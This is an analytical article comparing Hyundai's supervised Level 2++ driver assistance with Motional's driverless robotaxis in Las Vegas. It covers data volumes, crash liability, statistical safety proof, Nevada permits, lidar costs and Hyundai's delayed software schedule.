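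The collection cars already run for nearly half the hours in a week, so Hyundai could at best roughly double their total hours without buying more. Jeong says the company needs enough cars because nobody can predict where or when a rare case will occur.

Lee reported totals for Hyundai's rivals Tesla, Waymo and Baidu, a Chinese technology company that runs robotaxis. The table converts them to miles and compares them with the 4.2 million miles a year from Hyundai's collection cars.

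| Company | Reported total | Date of total | Time Hyundai's 40 cars would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | About 7 billion miles | End of 2025 | About 1,700 years |
| Waymo | About 100 million miles | Middle of 2025 | About 24 years |
| Baidu | About 68 million miles | Middle of 2025 | About 16 years |

These totals are old, and all three companies have kept driving since. Hyundai has not disclosed its own total, which would include data from earlier years, so the last column measures only its current rate of data collection.

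The miles also differ in kind. Tesla's come mostly from customers who supervise its driver assistance. They cover a wide range of roads, and engineers may want to study the moments when drivers take over. But a smooth supervised mile doesn't prove that the car could have driven it alone, because the driver may have prevented a mistake with a small early correction.

In a driverless mile, the software has to handle whatever happens, so the mile is much stronger evidence of how well the system works without a supervisor. Waymo's total matches the driverless mileage it published in mid-2025, but most of those miles come from a few cities, so they are less varied than Tesla's. Baidu has run cars both with and without safety operators, and Lee's total doesn't separate the two.

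A mile driven by one of Hyundai's collection cars can provide excellent training material, because each camera image comes with a lidar measurement. But if Atria was not driving, that mile is not evidence of Atria's reliability. Adding all these miles together would mix training data with evidence of how well Atria drives.

### Can Hyundai catch up within five years?

Hyundai expects to pass its competitors' data totals within five years of starting mass production in earnest, and KSL gives the date as 2033. The forecast depends on data from customers' cars. *Overcoming Rare-Case Data With Eight Million Cars a Year* (Seol, 2026) reports that in June, Park presented Hyundai's output of eight million vehicles a year as the answer to the shortage of data on rare cases. The September briefing gave a more cautious figure of over seven million sales.

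Hyundai looks able to pass Waymo or Baidu in raw miles. If it sells cars with the new system at an even rate for five years, they will have been on the road for two and a half years on average. Assuming each car drives 2,000 miles a year with the system switched on, the average car will have driven about 5,000 miles with it, and 200,000 cars would produce a billion miles. That is ten times Waymo's total from mid-2025, from less than 1% of the roughly 35 million vehicles that Hyundai and Kia would sell in those five years.

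Tesla's mileage is much harder to match because its fleet is already large and keeps adding miles. If Tesla added 4 billion miles a year to its 7 billion, it would have about 35 billion by early 2033. To match that, Hyundai would need 7 million cars with the system, equal to 20% of its sales from the start of 2028.

The system's share of Hyundai's sales is unlikely to start at 20%, since the Nvidia technology will go only into selected vehicles at first. If the share rose steadily from zero, the average car would be newer and have driven fewer miles. Hyundai would then need about 10.5 million cars, and the share would have to reach 60% by the fifth year. These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If owners used the system twice as much, Hyundai would need half as many cars, while faster growth at Tesla would raise the number.

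Hyundai intends to put standard sensors and an AI computer into most of its mass-produced cars over the long term, according to WardsAuto. But it will start collecting customer data with a single model, the Grandeur saloon in South Korea, and will first use the data to improve the voice assistant and infotainment. It expects driving data to grow rapidly only from 2029, which leaves about four years until 2033. Hyundai could in theory overtake Tesla by then, but only if its rollout is very fast and Tesla doesn't speed up.

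Hyundai also has to get the data out of the cars and process it. Eight cameras, each producing five megabits of compressed video a second, would generate about 18 gigabytes an hour. Sending all of that from millions of cars over mobile networks would be extremely expensive, so the cars will have to select short clips to send. To handle the growing volume, Hyundai is building a 100-megawatt data centre at Saemangeum in South Korea, with room for more than 50,000 AI processors. Hyundai's progress will depend more on how many of those clips show situations Atria has not yet learned to handle than on total mileage.

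## Who is responsible, and how much proof each system needs

The Korea Daily's rule that the driver is liable at Level 2++ and the company at Level 4 fits most crashes that happen while the car is driving itself. If a Level 2++ Hyundai hits a cyclist, police and insurers will look first at the person behind the wheel, whose job was to prevent the crash. They can't do that when a Motional robotaxi hits a cyclist on the Las Vegas Strip, because nobody is in the driver's seat.

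The SAE levels are engineering categories and don't determine who pays for a crash. In the United States, that depends mainly on state law about negligence and defective products, and a jury can split the blame between a careless driver and a carmaker.

### Who pays after a crash

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

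McGee accepted he had been careless and settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive.

On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

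The jury's verdict means that a carmaker can't rely on the driver's duty to watch the road if its own design makes inattention easy, though it doesn't bind other courts or make carmakers liable for every mistake a supervised system makes. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, takes a similar view of designs that make inattention easy. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US after the agency concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were inadequate. The driver-facing camera in Hyundai's Atria test car is therefore part of the company's legal protection as well as a safety feature.

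At Level 4 the blame moves to companies, possibly several. In Las Vegas, Hyundai built the car, Motional developed the driving system and Uber sent the car to the passenger. Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A* (2026), the state's law on autonomous vehicles, protects a carmaker from claims over defects that a third party introduced when converting its car. Hyundai would probably struggle to use that protection, because it fits the self-driving equipment on its own production line and controls Motional.

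A separate law, Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706B* (2026), requires companies that connect paying passengers to driverless cars to carry at least $1.5 million of insurance for each crash. This ensures there is some money for a victim, but Uber and Motional can still decide by contract how to divide the final cost between them.

A crash can threaten an operator's whole business, as well as making it liable for compensation. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

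Liability alone is a reason to launch the supervised car first, because a carmaker that sells Level 2++ shares the legal risk with every owner, while a robotaxi company has no driver to share it with. If liability had been the main influence on Hyundai's schedule, its personal cars should have come before the robotaxi.

### Errors the driver doesn't catch

The driver also changes how good the software has to be. A simple model of a supervised car is:

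Crash rate = rate of dangerous system errors × share the driver fails to catch

Suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, such as starting to turn in front of an oncoming car, and the driver misses one in 1,000 of these errors. The car would then crash once every million miles. With nobody at the wheel, the same software would crash every 1,000 miles. To match the supervised car's crash rate on the same roads, a driverless system has to make dangerous errors 1,000 times less often.

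| Car | Dangerous errors | Errors nobody catches | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per million miles |
| Supervised, better software, equally attentive driver | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 10 million miles |
| Supervised, better software, less attentive driver | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 1 per million miles |
| Driverless | 1 per million miles | All | 1 per million miles |

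The model leaves out crashes that other people cause, and it treats all errors alike, although drivers catch slow ones more easily than sudden ones. It counts an error as dangerous only if the error would cause a crash without help. Motional's separate emergency braking system compensates for some of the planner's mistakes, and therefore lowers the first number but not the second.

In the third row, the software is ten times better but the car is no safer. This can happen because people find it hard to keep watching for something that almost never occurs. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year and uses the system for 30% of them covers 3,600 miles with it. At one error per 1,000 miles, she has to step in three or four times a year. At one per 10,000, she goes nearly three years between errors, and thousands of miles without one give her reason to believe that the car can cope.

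In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested how such experience affects drivers. They had 76 people supervise a car on a test track for about 30 minutes while it drove almost perfectly. The car then failed to react to a stationary vehicle or a large garbage bag in its lane, and 21 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking straight at it. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Those who crashed apparently saw the object but expected the car to deal with it.

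The 28% is a serious problem for any carmaker that relies on a camera to check where the driver is looking, because these drivers would have passed the check. It doesn't estimate the share of errors that drivers miss in traffic, since a test track is safe and artificial, and drivers may react faster when they fear for their lives.

Drivers' habits also change over weeks. For *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts and filmed them. Ten had a Volvo that could hold both its lane and its speed. After a month with that system, their odds of showing signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, had more than doubled. The group was small, and the study measured behaviour, not crashes.

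Neither experiment gives the missed share for a Level 2++ car in a city, and Hyundai hasn't published a figure. It could be one in 1,000 or one in 50, and with the same software the crash rate would be 20 times higher at one in 50. A carmaker therefore has to test the driver and the car together, for long enough that the driver gets used to the system.

### What a million miles can prove

A robotaxi developer doesn't have to study how well an owner pays attention, but it must show that the system's own errors are extremely rare. The obvious evidence is a long record without a crash. By the statistical rule of three, if an event hasn't happened in *n* miles, its true rate is below about 3/*n* per mile, with 95% confidence.

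The rule follows from the chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash. If fatal crashes happen at a constant rate *r* per mile, that chance is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* reaches about 3. A car with a rate above 3/*n* would therefore have at least one fatal crash in *n* miles more than 95% of the time, so a clean record over that distance is evidence against a rate that high.

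If a robotaxi company drives one million miles without a death, its death rate is probably below three per million miles, or 300 per 100 million. Human drivers in the United States average about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so that limit is 250 times the human rate. A fleet with a death rate 100 times the human rate would still have about a 30% chance of driving a million miles without a death.

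By the same rule, the company would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.2 per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, gives a figure of 275 million miles, based on the slightly lower death rate at the time. Strictly, the count should restart whenever a software change affects how the car drives.

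Motional has more than one million autonomous miles in Las Vegas and, according to its safety page, over 2.6 million miles of supervised testing on public roads. That is too few miles to establish a low death rate, but they can provide more evidence about ordinary crashes, which are far more common.

In its self-assessment, Motional reports more than two million autonomous miles without an "at-fault incident". US police record roughly two crashes per million miles driven. If one driver is at fault in each, average drivers would cause about four crashes in two million miles and have only about a 2% chance of causing none, so luck alone doesn't easily explain Motional's record.

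But safety operators may have prevented some crashes. Motional also decided which incidents were its fault, and some of the miles predate its rebuilt software.

Waymo can make a much stronger case. It reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80% fewer with any injury, than estimated for human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. The comparison covers 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up to September 2025. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published an earlier version, covering 56.7 million miles, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

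Waymo's own staff did most of this work, and the crash figures for human drivers are uncertain because people don't report every minor crash to the police. Those problems are unlikely to account for a difference of 80 or 90%. But 127 million miles is too few to draw a similar conclusion about deaths. The rule of three requires about twice that distance, even if there are no deaths.

Motional cites its peers' published results as early evidence that driverless cars can reduce crashes. Those results show that this is possible, but Motional uses different software and sensors and will have to produce its own safety record. At 150 miles a day each, 20 robotaxis would take 116 years to match Waymo's 127 million miles, and 300 would take nearly eight.

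### What Motional's safety case adds

Motional couldn't wait for hundreds of millions of miles, so it needed other evidence to support its decision to remove the operator. It organised that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the car is free of "unreasonable risk" for a stated use in a stated environment. The main claim rests on smaller ones, each of which needs its own evidence. To support the claim that the car stays safe if a front camera fails, for example, engineers might analyse the other sensors' coverage, simulate the failure at different speeds and test the car on a closed track.

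Motional groups its claims under three headings. The first covers the company, including how it trains staff, reports hazards and investigates incidents. The second covers equipment, where Motional claims that no single failure should create an unreasonable risk. The third covers driving skill, which is the hardest of the three to prove for a robotaxi.

To measure driving skill, Motional tracks collisions, near misses, harsh manoeuvres and breaches of traffic rules. It compares the results with data from expert human drivers and with crash statistics for the population. Near misses happen much more often than crashes, so engineers can see the effect of a software change sooner. But near misses are only useful if the same situations also lead to serious crashes, which is plausible when a car follows too closely and less so for a freak event. Motional doesn't publish its pass marks or results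 on its safety page, so outsiders can't check how demanding the comparison was.

New software goes through testing in stages. Motional tries out changes every day, promotes promising versions to release candidates, and puts the best of those through a longer validation before the car drives without an operator. The tests take place in three settings:

- Simulation covers the most situations, but a simulated pedestrian behaves only as the engineers or the recordings allow.
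- On a closed track, a real car brakes on real tarmac. Motional can check there whether the simulation predicted the car's behaviour correctly, but only for a limited number of set-ups.
- Public roads supply the surprises. Motional uses them partly to judge whether hazards it hadn't thought of are rare enough, with an operator aboard until it is satisfied.

Road miles combined with simulated tests are better evidence than the same number of miles alone. Half an hour of simulated cut-ins at a casino entrance can contain more difficult moments than a week on the road. The combination still can't give a reliable figure for fatal crashes, because nobody knows how often the situations missing from the tests occur.

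Testing matters more as Motional moves towards end-to-end software, because if engineers can't read a rule for giving way in the code, they have to infer it from how the car behaves in many tests. In January 2026, Major said that validation becomes more important as end-to-end development advances, and that Motional was writing more detailed performance criteria and test scenarios (Awan, 2026, *Motional to launch fully driverless Level 4 robotaxis in Las Vegas*).

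Motional also asked outsiders to review its work. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, confirmed that Motional's safety case programme follows a best practice for assessing safety cases. The best practice comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group to which Motional belongs. TÜV SÜD also assessed the structure of the safety argument and reviewed supporting evidence against set criteria. Uber did its own review, which it requires before a driverless car can join its network.

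The TÜV SÜD review makes it less likely that Motional overlooked a whole category of risk or left a claim without support. But the overall finding that Motional reports is about the case's structure and how the company develops and maintains it. That is much weaker than a finding that the car crashes less than a person would. Uber has a commercial interest in the launch, but also a strong reason to avoid a fatal crash in a car it dispatched.

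The decision to go driverless remained with Motional's Safety Review Board, a group of company executives. No US law required an outside review, as TÜV SÜD noted in 2021 after an earlier 18-month assessment that Motional had also volunteered for.

### A small fleet and a large one

Motional could start with such limited statistical proof partly because it started with so few cars. Suppose 20 robotaxis each drive 150 miles a day. They cover about 1.1 million miles a year. Now suppose Hyundai has sold 500,000 cars with Level 2++, about 7% of what it and Kia sell in a year. If each owner drives 12,000 miles a year and uses the system for 30% of them, those cars cover 1.8 billion miles a year with the system on, more than 1,600 times as many as the robotaxis.

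| | 20 robotaxis | 500,000 personal cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles a year with the system driving | 1.1 million | 1.8 billion |
| Crashes a year, at one per million miles | About 1 | 1,800 |
| Deaths at the average US rate | One in about 76 years | About 22 a year |

The last row assumes both systems are exactly as safe as the average American driver. Hyundai would still have to explain about 22 deaths a year, and in each case lawyers could ask whether the driver, the software or the attention warnings had failed. A carmaker with that many deaths could face a trial like the one in Florida every few weeks, even if its system saved lives overall.

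A large fleet also exposes rare faults that testing missed. An error that causes one crash every 100 million miles would probably never appear in 20 robotaxis, but it would cause about 18 crashes a year in the personal cars. Several people might be hurt before engineers understood it.

This gives Hyundai a reason to be careful with its personal cars, and it fits Park Min-woo's explanation that he chose 2029 to avoid rushing out immature software. But it only partly explains the timing, because a carmaker can also start with a small number of cars. Hyundai already plans to put the Nvidia system into selected models first, and it could limit the first version to a few thousand cars.

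A fleet of twenty cars can't hurt many people in total, but a passenger who gets into one of them at Resorts World takes the same risk as if there were 20,000.

### Permission to carry passengers

The Nevada Transportation Authority, which regulates paid passenger transport, approved three companies on 20 August 2026. Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) lists maximum fleets for the first 12 months of 5,000 cars for Tesla and 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari Services. All three may operate in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, once they meet conditions on inspections, insurance, fares and accessibility.

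Motional isn't on the list, but its cars almost certainly run under Aviari's permit. Engadget's *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service* reports that Uber won approval for 1,000 robotaxis, which it will operate with Zoox and Motional, and Aviari is the only one of the three listed companies that could be Uber's. This arrangement also fits Nevada law, which requires whoever connects a passenger to a driverless car for payment, in this case Uber, to hold a permit, and lets permit holders work with other authorised transport companies.

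The permit may also explain why Motional's passengers can't ride to the airport. The approved area includes Harry Reid International Airport, but companies need separate authorisation from the county's aviation department to serve it. The lack of airport service is therefore weak evidence about what the cars can do. Companies also need the Authority's approval before changing their service area or operating domain.

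The fleet limits are a poor guide to how safe the regulator considers each company. On 27 July, an interim order allowed Tesla only ten cars, on the Strip and on roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles an hour (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*). The approval for 5,000 came 24 days later. Ten cars could not have produced meaningful crash statistics in that time, so the regulator must have based the increase on something else, such as the completed application.

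Nevada's technical requirements are modest. A driverless car must be able to obey traffic law and reach a reasonably safe state, such as a full stop, if its driving system fails. The state's autonomous vehicle law sets no maximum crash rate and bars local governments from adding requirements. The Department of Motor Vehicles oversees the technology and can fine a company up to $2,500 for a violation. The Transportation Authority can fine a company up to $100,000 or suspend its permit, but only for wilful violations that endanger the public in ways unrelated to the autonomous vehicle law.

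Permit holders must report their crashes to the Authority after six and 12 months of operation. The individual reports are confidential, and the Authority gives the legislature only combined figures. NHTSA also requires companies to report serious crashes involving driverless cars or cars with Level 2 systems, and it publishes much of that data.

To register a driverless car in Nevada, the owner also needs the manufacturer's label certifying that the car meets federal safety standards. The standards cover the vehicle's equipment but not its driving software. In the United States, carmakers test and certify their own vehicles, and the government can order a recall later if it finds a defect.

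The Ioniq 5 was easier to certify because it kept its steering wheel and pedals. Zoox's cabin has neither, so the company needed a federal exemption. But an exemption doesn't replace state permission. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that after Zoox received its exemption, the Nevada Transportation Authority said the company still had to meet several conditions before it could get a state permit for paid rides.

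Level 2++ cars face even fewer regulatory hurdles, so regulation explains very little of the wait for American buyers. Nevada's law on autonomous vehicles begins at Level 3, so the state treats a supervised car as an ordinary car with a human driver. No federal standard bans hands-free steering, and carmakers don't need advance approval. General Motors and Ford have sold hands-free highway systems for years, and Tesla sells supervised driving on city streets. Hyundai could have done the same in the United States as soon as it had a system it was willing to certify and defend in court.

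Regulation may matter more in South Korea. Carmakers certify their own vehicles there too, but Korean standards regulate steering assistance in more detail and have followed United Nations rules written for drivers who keep their hands on the wheel. A trade agreement lets cars built in the United States enter under American standards. In November 2025 Tesla used this agreement to offer supervised city driving in South Korea on its American-built cars, but not on the Chinese-built ones that make up most of its sales there. The agreement doesn't cover Hyundai's Korean-built cars, so a home launch in 2028 depends on Korean standards allowing hands-free city driving by then.

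## What the sensors cost and who pays for them

Motional's robotaxi carries five lidars, while Hyundai's Atria test car has none. An industry insider told The Korea Daily that high-performance lidar has become much cheaper but still costs millions of won, too much to put several units in a mass-market car whose sales depend on its price. A robotaxi company can afford more equipment because it doesn't pay a driver.

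The argument is convincing for the robotaxi but less so for personal cars, because lidar is now cheap enough in China to be available on some cars that cost less than $15,000.

### What the parts cost

"Millions of won" means at least two million, or about $1,400 at 1,400 won to the dollar. The insider's remark is vague but useful, because suppliers rarely publish what robotaxi companies pay for long-range lidar.

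Prices for mass-market lidar are easier to find. Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer, began developing a $500 unit in 2022 with carmakers, Nvidia and the German parts maker Bosch, according to KrASIA's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong*. It struggled to get below that price until it started making its own lasers, receivers and other core components. Its ATX model went into mass production in 2025 at $200. Hesai's head, Li Yifan, had aimed to cut costs by 99.5%, which would bring a $40,000 sensor down to $200. Longport's *HSAI*, a commentary for investors, puts the ATX at around 1,000 yuan, or about $140, in 2026.

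Electronics360's *TechInsights Teardown* (2025), a report on a dismantled ATX, lists a price of $4,847, about 24 times KrASIA's figure. Carmakers can't be paying that much in bulk. Hesai expects to ship at least three million lidars in 2026. At $4,847 each, they would bring in more than $14 billion, but Hesai's 2024 revenue was less than $300 million. The $4,847 may be the price of a single unit bought through a dealer.

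The ATX can detect distant objects, but it only faces forward. A robotaxi needs coverage in every direction, so it carries several lidars, often including an expensive one on the roof that scans 360 degrees.

Cameras and radars cost much less. A carmaker might pay roughly $20 to $50 for a camera and $50 to $200 for a radar. Nvidia doesn't publish what carmakers pay for its Thor driving computer. In August 2025 it priced a robotics module from the same chip family at $2,999 per unit in orders of 1,000, and a large carmaker would presumably pay less.

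The table uses these prices to estimate the cost of Motional's equipment. The ranges are assumptions, as is the second computer for backup.

| Equipment | Assumed price each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 long-range lidar | $1,500–6,000 | $1,500–6,000 |
| 4 short-range lidars | $200–2,000 | $800–8,000 |
| 11 radars | $50–200 | $550–2,200 |
| 13 cameras | $20–50 | $260–650 |
| 2 driving computers | $1,500–3,000 | $3,000–6,000 |
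| **All equipment** | | **About $6,000–23,000** |

The total leaves out wiring, assembly, and the backup steering and brakes, so $20,000 is a reasonable round figure for the extra equipment on a robotaxi. The real cost could be considerably higher, because Motional buys parts in small numbers and chose them several years ago.

At the same prices, the eight cameras and one radar on Hyundai's test car would cost between $210 and $600. One ATX would add $140 to $200.

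### The robotaxi's cost per mile

If a robotaxi with $20,000 of extra equipment lasts 300,000 miles, the equipment costs about 6.7 cents a mile. A human driver who earned $20 an hour after car expenses and covered 150 miles in a ten-hour day would cost $200 a day, or $1.33 a mile, which is 20 times as much as the equipment. At that rate, replacing the driver would save $20,000 in 100 days.

At 150 miles a day, however, the car would take about five and a half years to reach 300,000 miles. If Motional replaced it after three years, the equipment would cost about 12 cents a mile. TechSpot points out that a robotaxi recovers its costs faster if it runs close to 24 hours a day, and that Las Vegas suits this because visitors are out at all hours. So far, Motional's cars carry passengers for only ten hours a day.

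The simple sum also leaves out the cost of the people who keep the service running. If a remote agent costs $30 an hour and looks after ten cars, remote help costs $3 an hour per car, or 20 cents a mile. If the agent looks after only two cars, it costs $1 a mile. The number of cars per agent therefore affects the cost per mile far more than the price of lidar does, and Motional hasn't published that number.

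A robotaxi company also needs depots and staff to clean, charge and park its cars. Uber drivers typically do this work without separate pay and keep their cars at home. In Atlanta and Austin, Uber cleans and maintains Waymo's cars. Robotaxis may also cost more to insure. If all this adds $40 per car per day, it comes to 27 cents a mile.

| Cost per mile | One agent for ten cars | One agent for two cars |
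|---|---|---|
| Sensors and computers | $0.07 | $0.07 |
| Remote staff | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| Depots, cleaning and extra insurance | $0.27 | $0.27 |
| **Total** | **$0.53** | **$1.33** |
| Driver's pay saved | $1.33 | $1.33 |

(The totals are slightly lower than the sum of the rounded figures.)

With one agent for every two cars, the savings disappear. With one for every ten, savings of 80 cents a mile remain, but only if the car stays as busy as assumed. If demand is weak and the car covers just 75 miles a day, the depot costs stay the same but the car saves less than a full day's driver pay, because Uber pays human drivers mainly for trips and not for waiting.

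Uber also keeps part of each fare, as it does with human drivers, so its share isn't an extra cost of automation. But passengers pay the same fare with or without a driver, so Motional can't charge more to cover its equipment. Unless its contract with Uber is unusually generous, Motional will receive roughly what a driver would have received.

Development costs far more than the equipment. Hyundai has invested roughly $3 billion in Motional. Spread over 1,000 robotaxis that each last 300,000 miles, that is $10 a mile, and over 100,000 robotaxis it is 10 cents. Because the money is already spent, it shouldn't affect whether adding another car is worthwhile, but it does affect whether the whole investment pays off. George notes that General Motors lost $10 billion on Cruise before giving up.

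### The same calculation for a personal car

Suppose Hyundai adds $2,000 of equipment to a $35,000 car and raises the price by the same amount. The buyer pays about 6% more, or about $40 a month on a five-year loan at 7% interest. If the car's owners drive it 12,000 miles a year for ten years, the equipment costs 1.7 cents a mile, compared with 6.7 cents for the robotaxi.

But the system won't drive all those miles. If owners use it for 30% of them, the cost is 5.6 cents per mile driven by the system. At 5%, it is 33 cents, and an owner who never switches the system on gets nothing for the $2,000. However much owners use it, the system saves no wages, because they still have to supervise it from the driver's seat. The benefit is a less tiring drive, and people vary widely in how much they value that.

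A carmaker can recover the cost through subscriptions, as Tesla does. Tesla has charged American owners $99 a month for its supervised driving system. At that rate, one subscriber would pay off $2,000 of equipment in under two years, not counting the cost of the software. But in October 2025 Tesla said only about 12% of its fleet had paid for the system. If Hyundai put $2,000 of equipment in every car and 12% of owners subscribed, each subscriber would have to cover nearly $17,000 of equipment, which would take 14 years at $99 a month.

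With a single $200 lidar, each subscriber would have to cover about $1,700, which would take 17 months. Cost is therefore a strong reason not to put a robotaxi's full set of sensors in a personal car, but a fairly weak reason to leave out one cheap lidar.

Hyundai sells more than seven million vehicles a year, so adding even a $200 part to all of them would cost more than $1.4 billion annually. If it offered lidar as an option instead, only buyers who wanted it would pay for it, but engineers would have to develop and test the software for cars with and without it.

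### Chinese cars that already have lidar

Many Chinese carmakers have decided that lidar is worth the money. Hesai says it has been chosen to supply lidar for more than 160 models from over 40 brands, including China's ten best-selling ones, according to Gasgoo's *Hesai wins BAIC LiDAR contract as upgraded ATX targets mass production*. Some of those models may not be on sale yet. In AllMind's transcript *Q4 2025 Hesai Group Earnings Call* (2026), Hesai says all the best-selling models from its partners, including Li Auto and Xiaomi, now have lidar.

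Xiaomi's YU7 electric SUV is a useful comparison for Hyundai. It went on sale in June 2025 from 253,500 yuan (about $36,000). Every version has a lidar and Nvidia's Thor computer, and the car offers driver assistance that works in cities. Toyota's joint venture with the Chinese carmaker GAC sells a smaller electric SUV, the bZ3X, with lidar and city driving assistance from about 150,000 yuan ($21,000). Toyota, like Hyundai, is a traditional carmaker that sells worldwide, and it relied on a Chinese company, Momenta, for the driving software.

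Longport reports that lidar is an option even on some cars costing 80,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $11,000 to $14,000). At those prices, the lidar may only improve emergency braking or highway assistance, rather than let the car drive itself through a city.

Chinese lidar prices are also an optimistic benchmark. Longport describes a price war in which Hesai's average selling price is falling faster than expected, so today's prices may not last. Carmakers outside China also have fewer suppliers to choose from. TechInsights (2026) reports that Hesai, RoboSense and Huawei were on track to supply 83% of the world's high-resolution automotive lidar units in 2025, while demand in mature markets was growing more slowly. Among other suppliers, the Israeli company Mobileye stopped developing its own lidar in 2024, and the American company Luminar filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.

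Buying from Hesai also carries a political risk for cars sold in the United States. The US Defense Department put the company on its list of Chinese military companies in 2024. The listing doesn't stop Hyundai from using Hesai's sensors, but a carmaker planning a model for 2028 has to consider whether tougher restrictions might follow. The Robot Report lists joint ventures of General Motors, Audi and Toyota among Hesai's customers, but those ventures build cars mainly for China. A non-Chinese lidar for American cars would probably cost more than $200.

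Cost and supply can explain why Hyundai left lidar out, but not why its Level 2++ cars arrive in 2028. The first cars with Nvidia's software won't have lidar, so Hyundai isn't waiting for it to get cheaper. Leaving out a sensor should, if anything, make a car quicker to bring to market. The computer is a more plausible obstacle, since a supervised car still needs a powerful one, but Xiaomi was already selling a $36,000 car with Nvidia's Thor computer in 2025.

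Hyundai's plans for Level 3 also suggest that price isn't the only consideration. It may add lidar at that level, though Park Min-woo gave no date for such a car, according to KSL. If Hyundai is willing to pay for lidar when the system needs it, then its decision to leave lidar out at Level 2++ depends partly on how much it expects the driver to do. Longport expects Level 3 cars to carry more lidars, but three at $200 each would still cost only $600.

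### A robotaxi business that has yet to make money

The robotaxi reached the public first, but Motional has not shown that the robotaxi can make a profit. Major told George in January 2026 that Motional's earlier technology was "not cost-efficient enough to create a profitable business". Cheaper lidar would not have fully solved this, because part of the problem was the cost of maintaining so many specialised models.

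The new software was meant to reduce those costs, but in July Hyundai Motor Group's *Laura Major, President and CEO of Motional* (2026) said the industry still had to prove it could operate profitably at commercial scale. Shortly before the launch, Major called the economics of scale an unsolved problem for the whole industry, according to CFi.CN's Chinese financial news report *Motional AI加持现代制造 加速Robotaxi规模化* (2026). AiSeek reports the same view, specifically about Level 4.

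Reported results from the Chinese company Pony.ai qualify Major's view. In November 2025 the company said its newest robotaxis in Guangzhou were breaking even per vehicle, meaning fares covered the cost of running each car. The company as a whole was still losing money because it also had to pay for development and expansion. This suggests that a robotaxi can cover its own costs where cars and staff are cheap. Higher American wages make remote agents and cleaners more expensive, but they also increase the savings from removing the driver.

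Motional plans to expand in Las Vegas in 2027. AiSeek reports that faster growth depends on cheaper sensors and computing, and on a new vehicle platform that Motional expects to develop with Hyundai. CFi.CN reports that Motional won't deploy a large fleet until it has a cheaper platform, and that working closely with Hyundai should give it early access to the technology.

This is odd if the extra equipment costs only $20,000 per car. Equipping a thousand cars would cost $20 million, less than 1% of what Hyundai has invested, and the savings on drivers would quickly pay for it. The equipment may cost much more. At $100,000 per car, it would cost 33 cents a mile over 300,000 miles, or 61 cents a mile if Motional replaced the car after three years. Remote help, depots and idle time may instead use up most of the savings, or Motional may not want to build hundreds of cars that a cheaper model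 will soon replace.

Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, expects robotaxis to become more profitable for Uber than rides with human drivers. In Las Vegas, Motional supplies the cars and the driving system, so Uber could make money on each ride while Motional loses it.

Hyundai can afford to wait for its robotaxis to become profitable. George describes it as a wealthy conglomerate under less pressure than American companies to show results every quarter, and Major says it is willing to take a long-term view. Fewer than two dozen cars are available to passengers, so losses on rides are small compared with what Hyundai has already spent on development. It could therefore launch the robotaxi service before it was profitable, but a loss of even a few hundred dollars on each personal car would add up quickly across hundreds of thousands of sales.

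## Why Hyundai's own software is two years late

Hyundai planned to sell cars with its own driver-assistance software from late 2027. In September 2026 it moved the date to the second half of 2029. Hyundai's managers describe the delay as a choice or blame friction between their engineers. Outsiders point to problems with the software, strict Korean rules and a shortage of driving data.

### Five years of missed dates

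Before Atria, Hyundai had missed several target dates for a Level 3 car, in which the driver may look away from the road. In December 2020 it told investors to expect one in 2022. The Genesis G90, a luxury saloon, would come first, and the Kia EV9, a large electric SUV, would follow in 2023.

In December 2023 the South Korean law firm Hwawoo still expected Level 3 on both models, and its *Legislative Trends on Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) noted that Honda and Mercedes-Benz had already launched Level 3 cars. By October 2025 Hyundai had postponed Level 3 for five years in a row and no longer had a launch date, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai hits a pothole on the road to robotaxis* (2025).

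| System | Earlier target | Target after September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3, Genesis G90 | 2022, then 2023 | None |
| Level 3, Kia EV9 | 2023 | None |
| Hyundai's own driver assistance | Late 2027 | Second half of 2029 |

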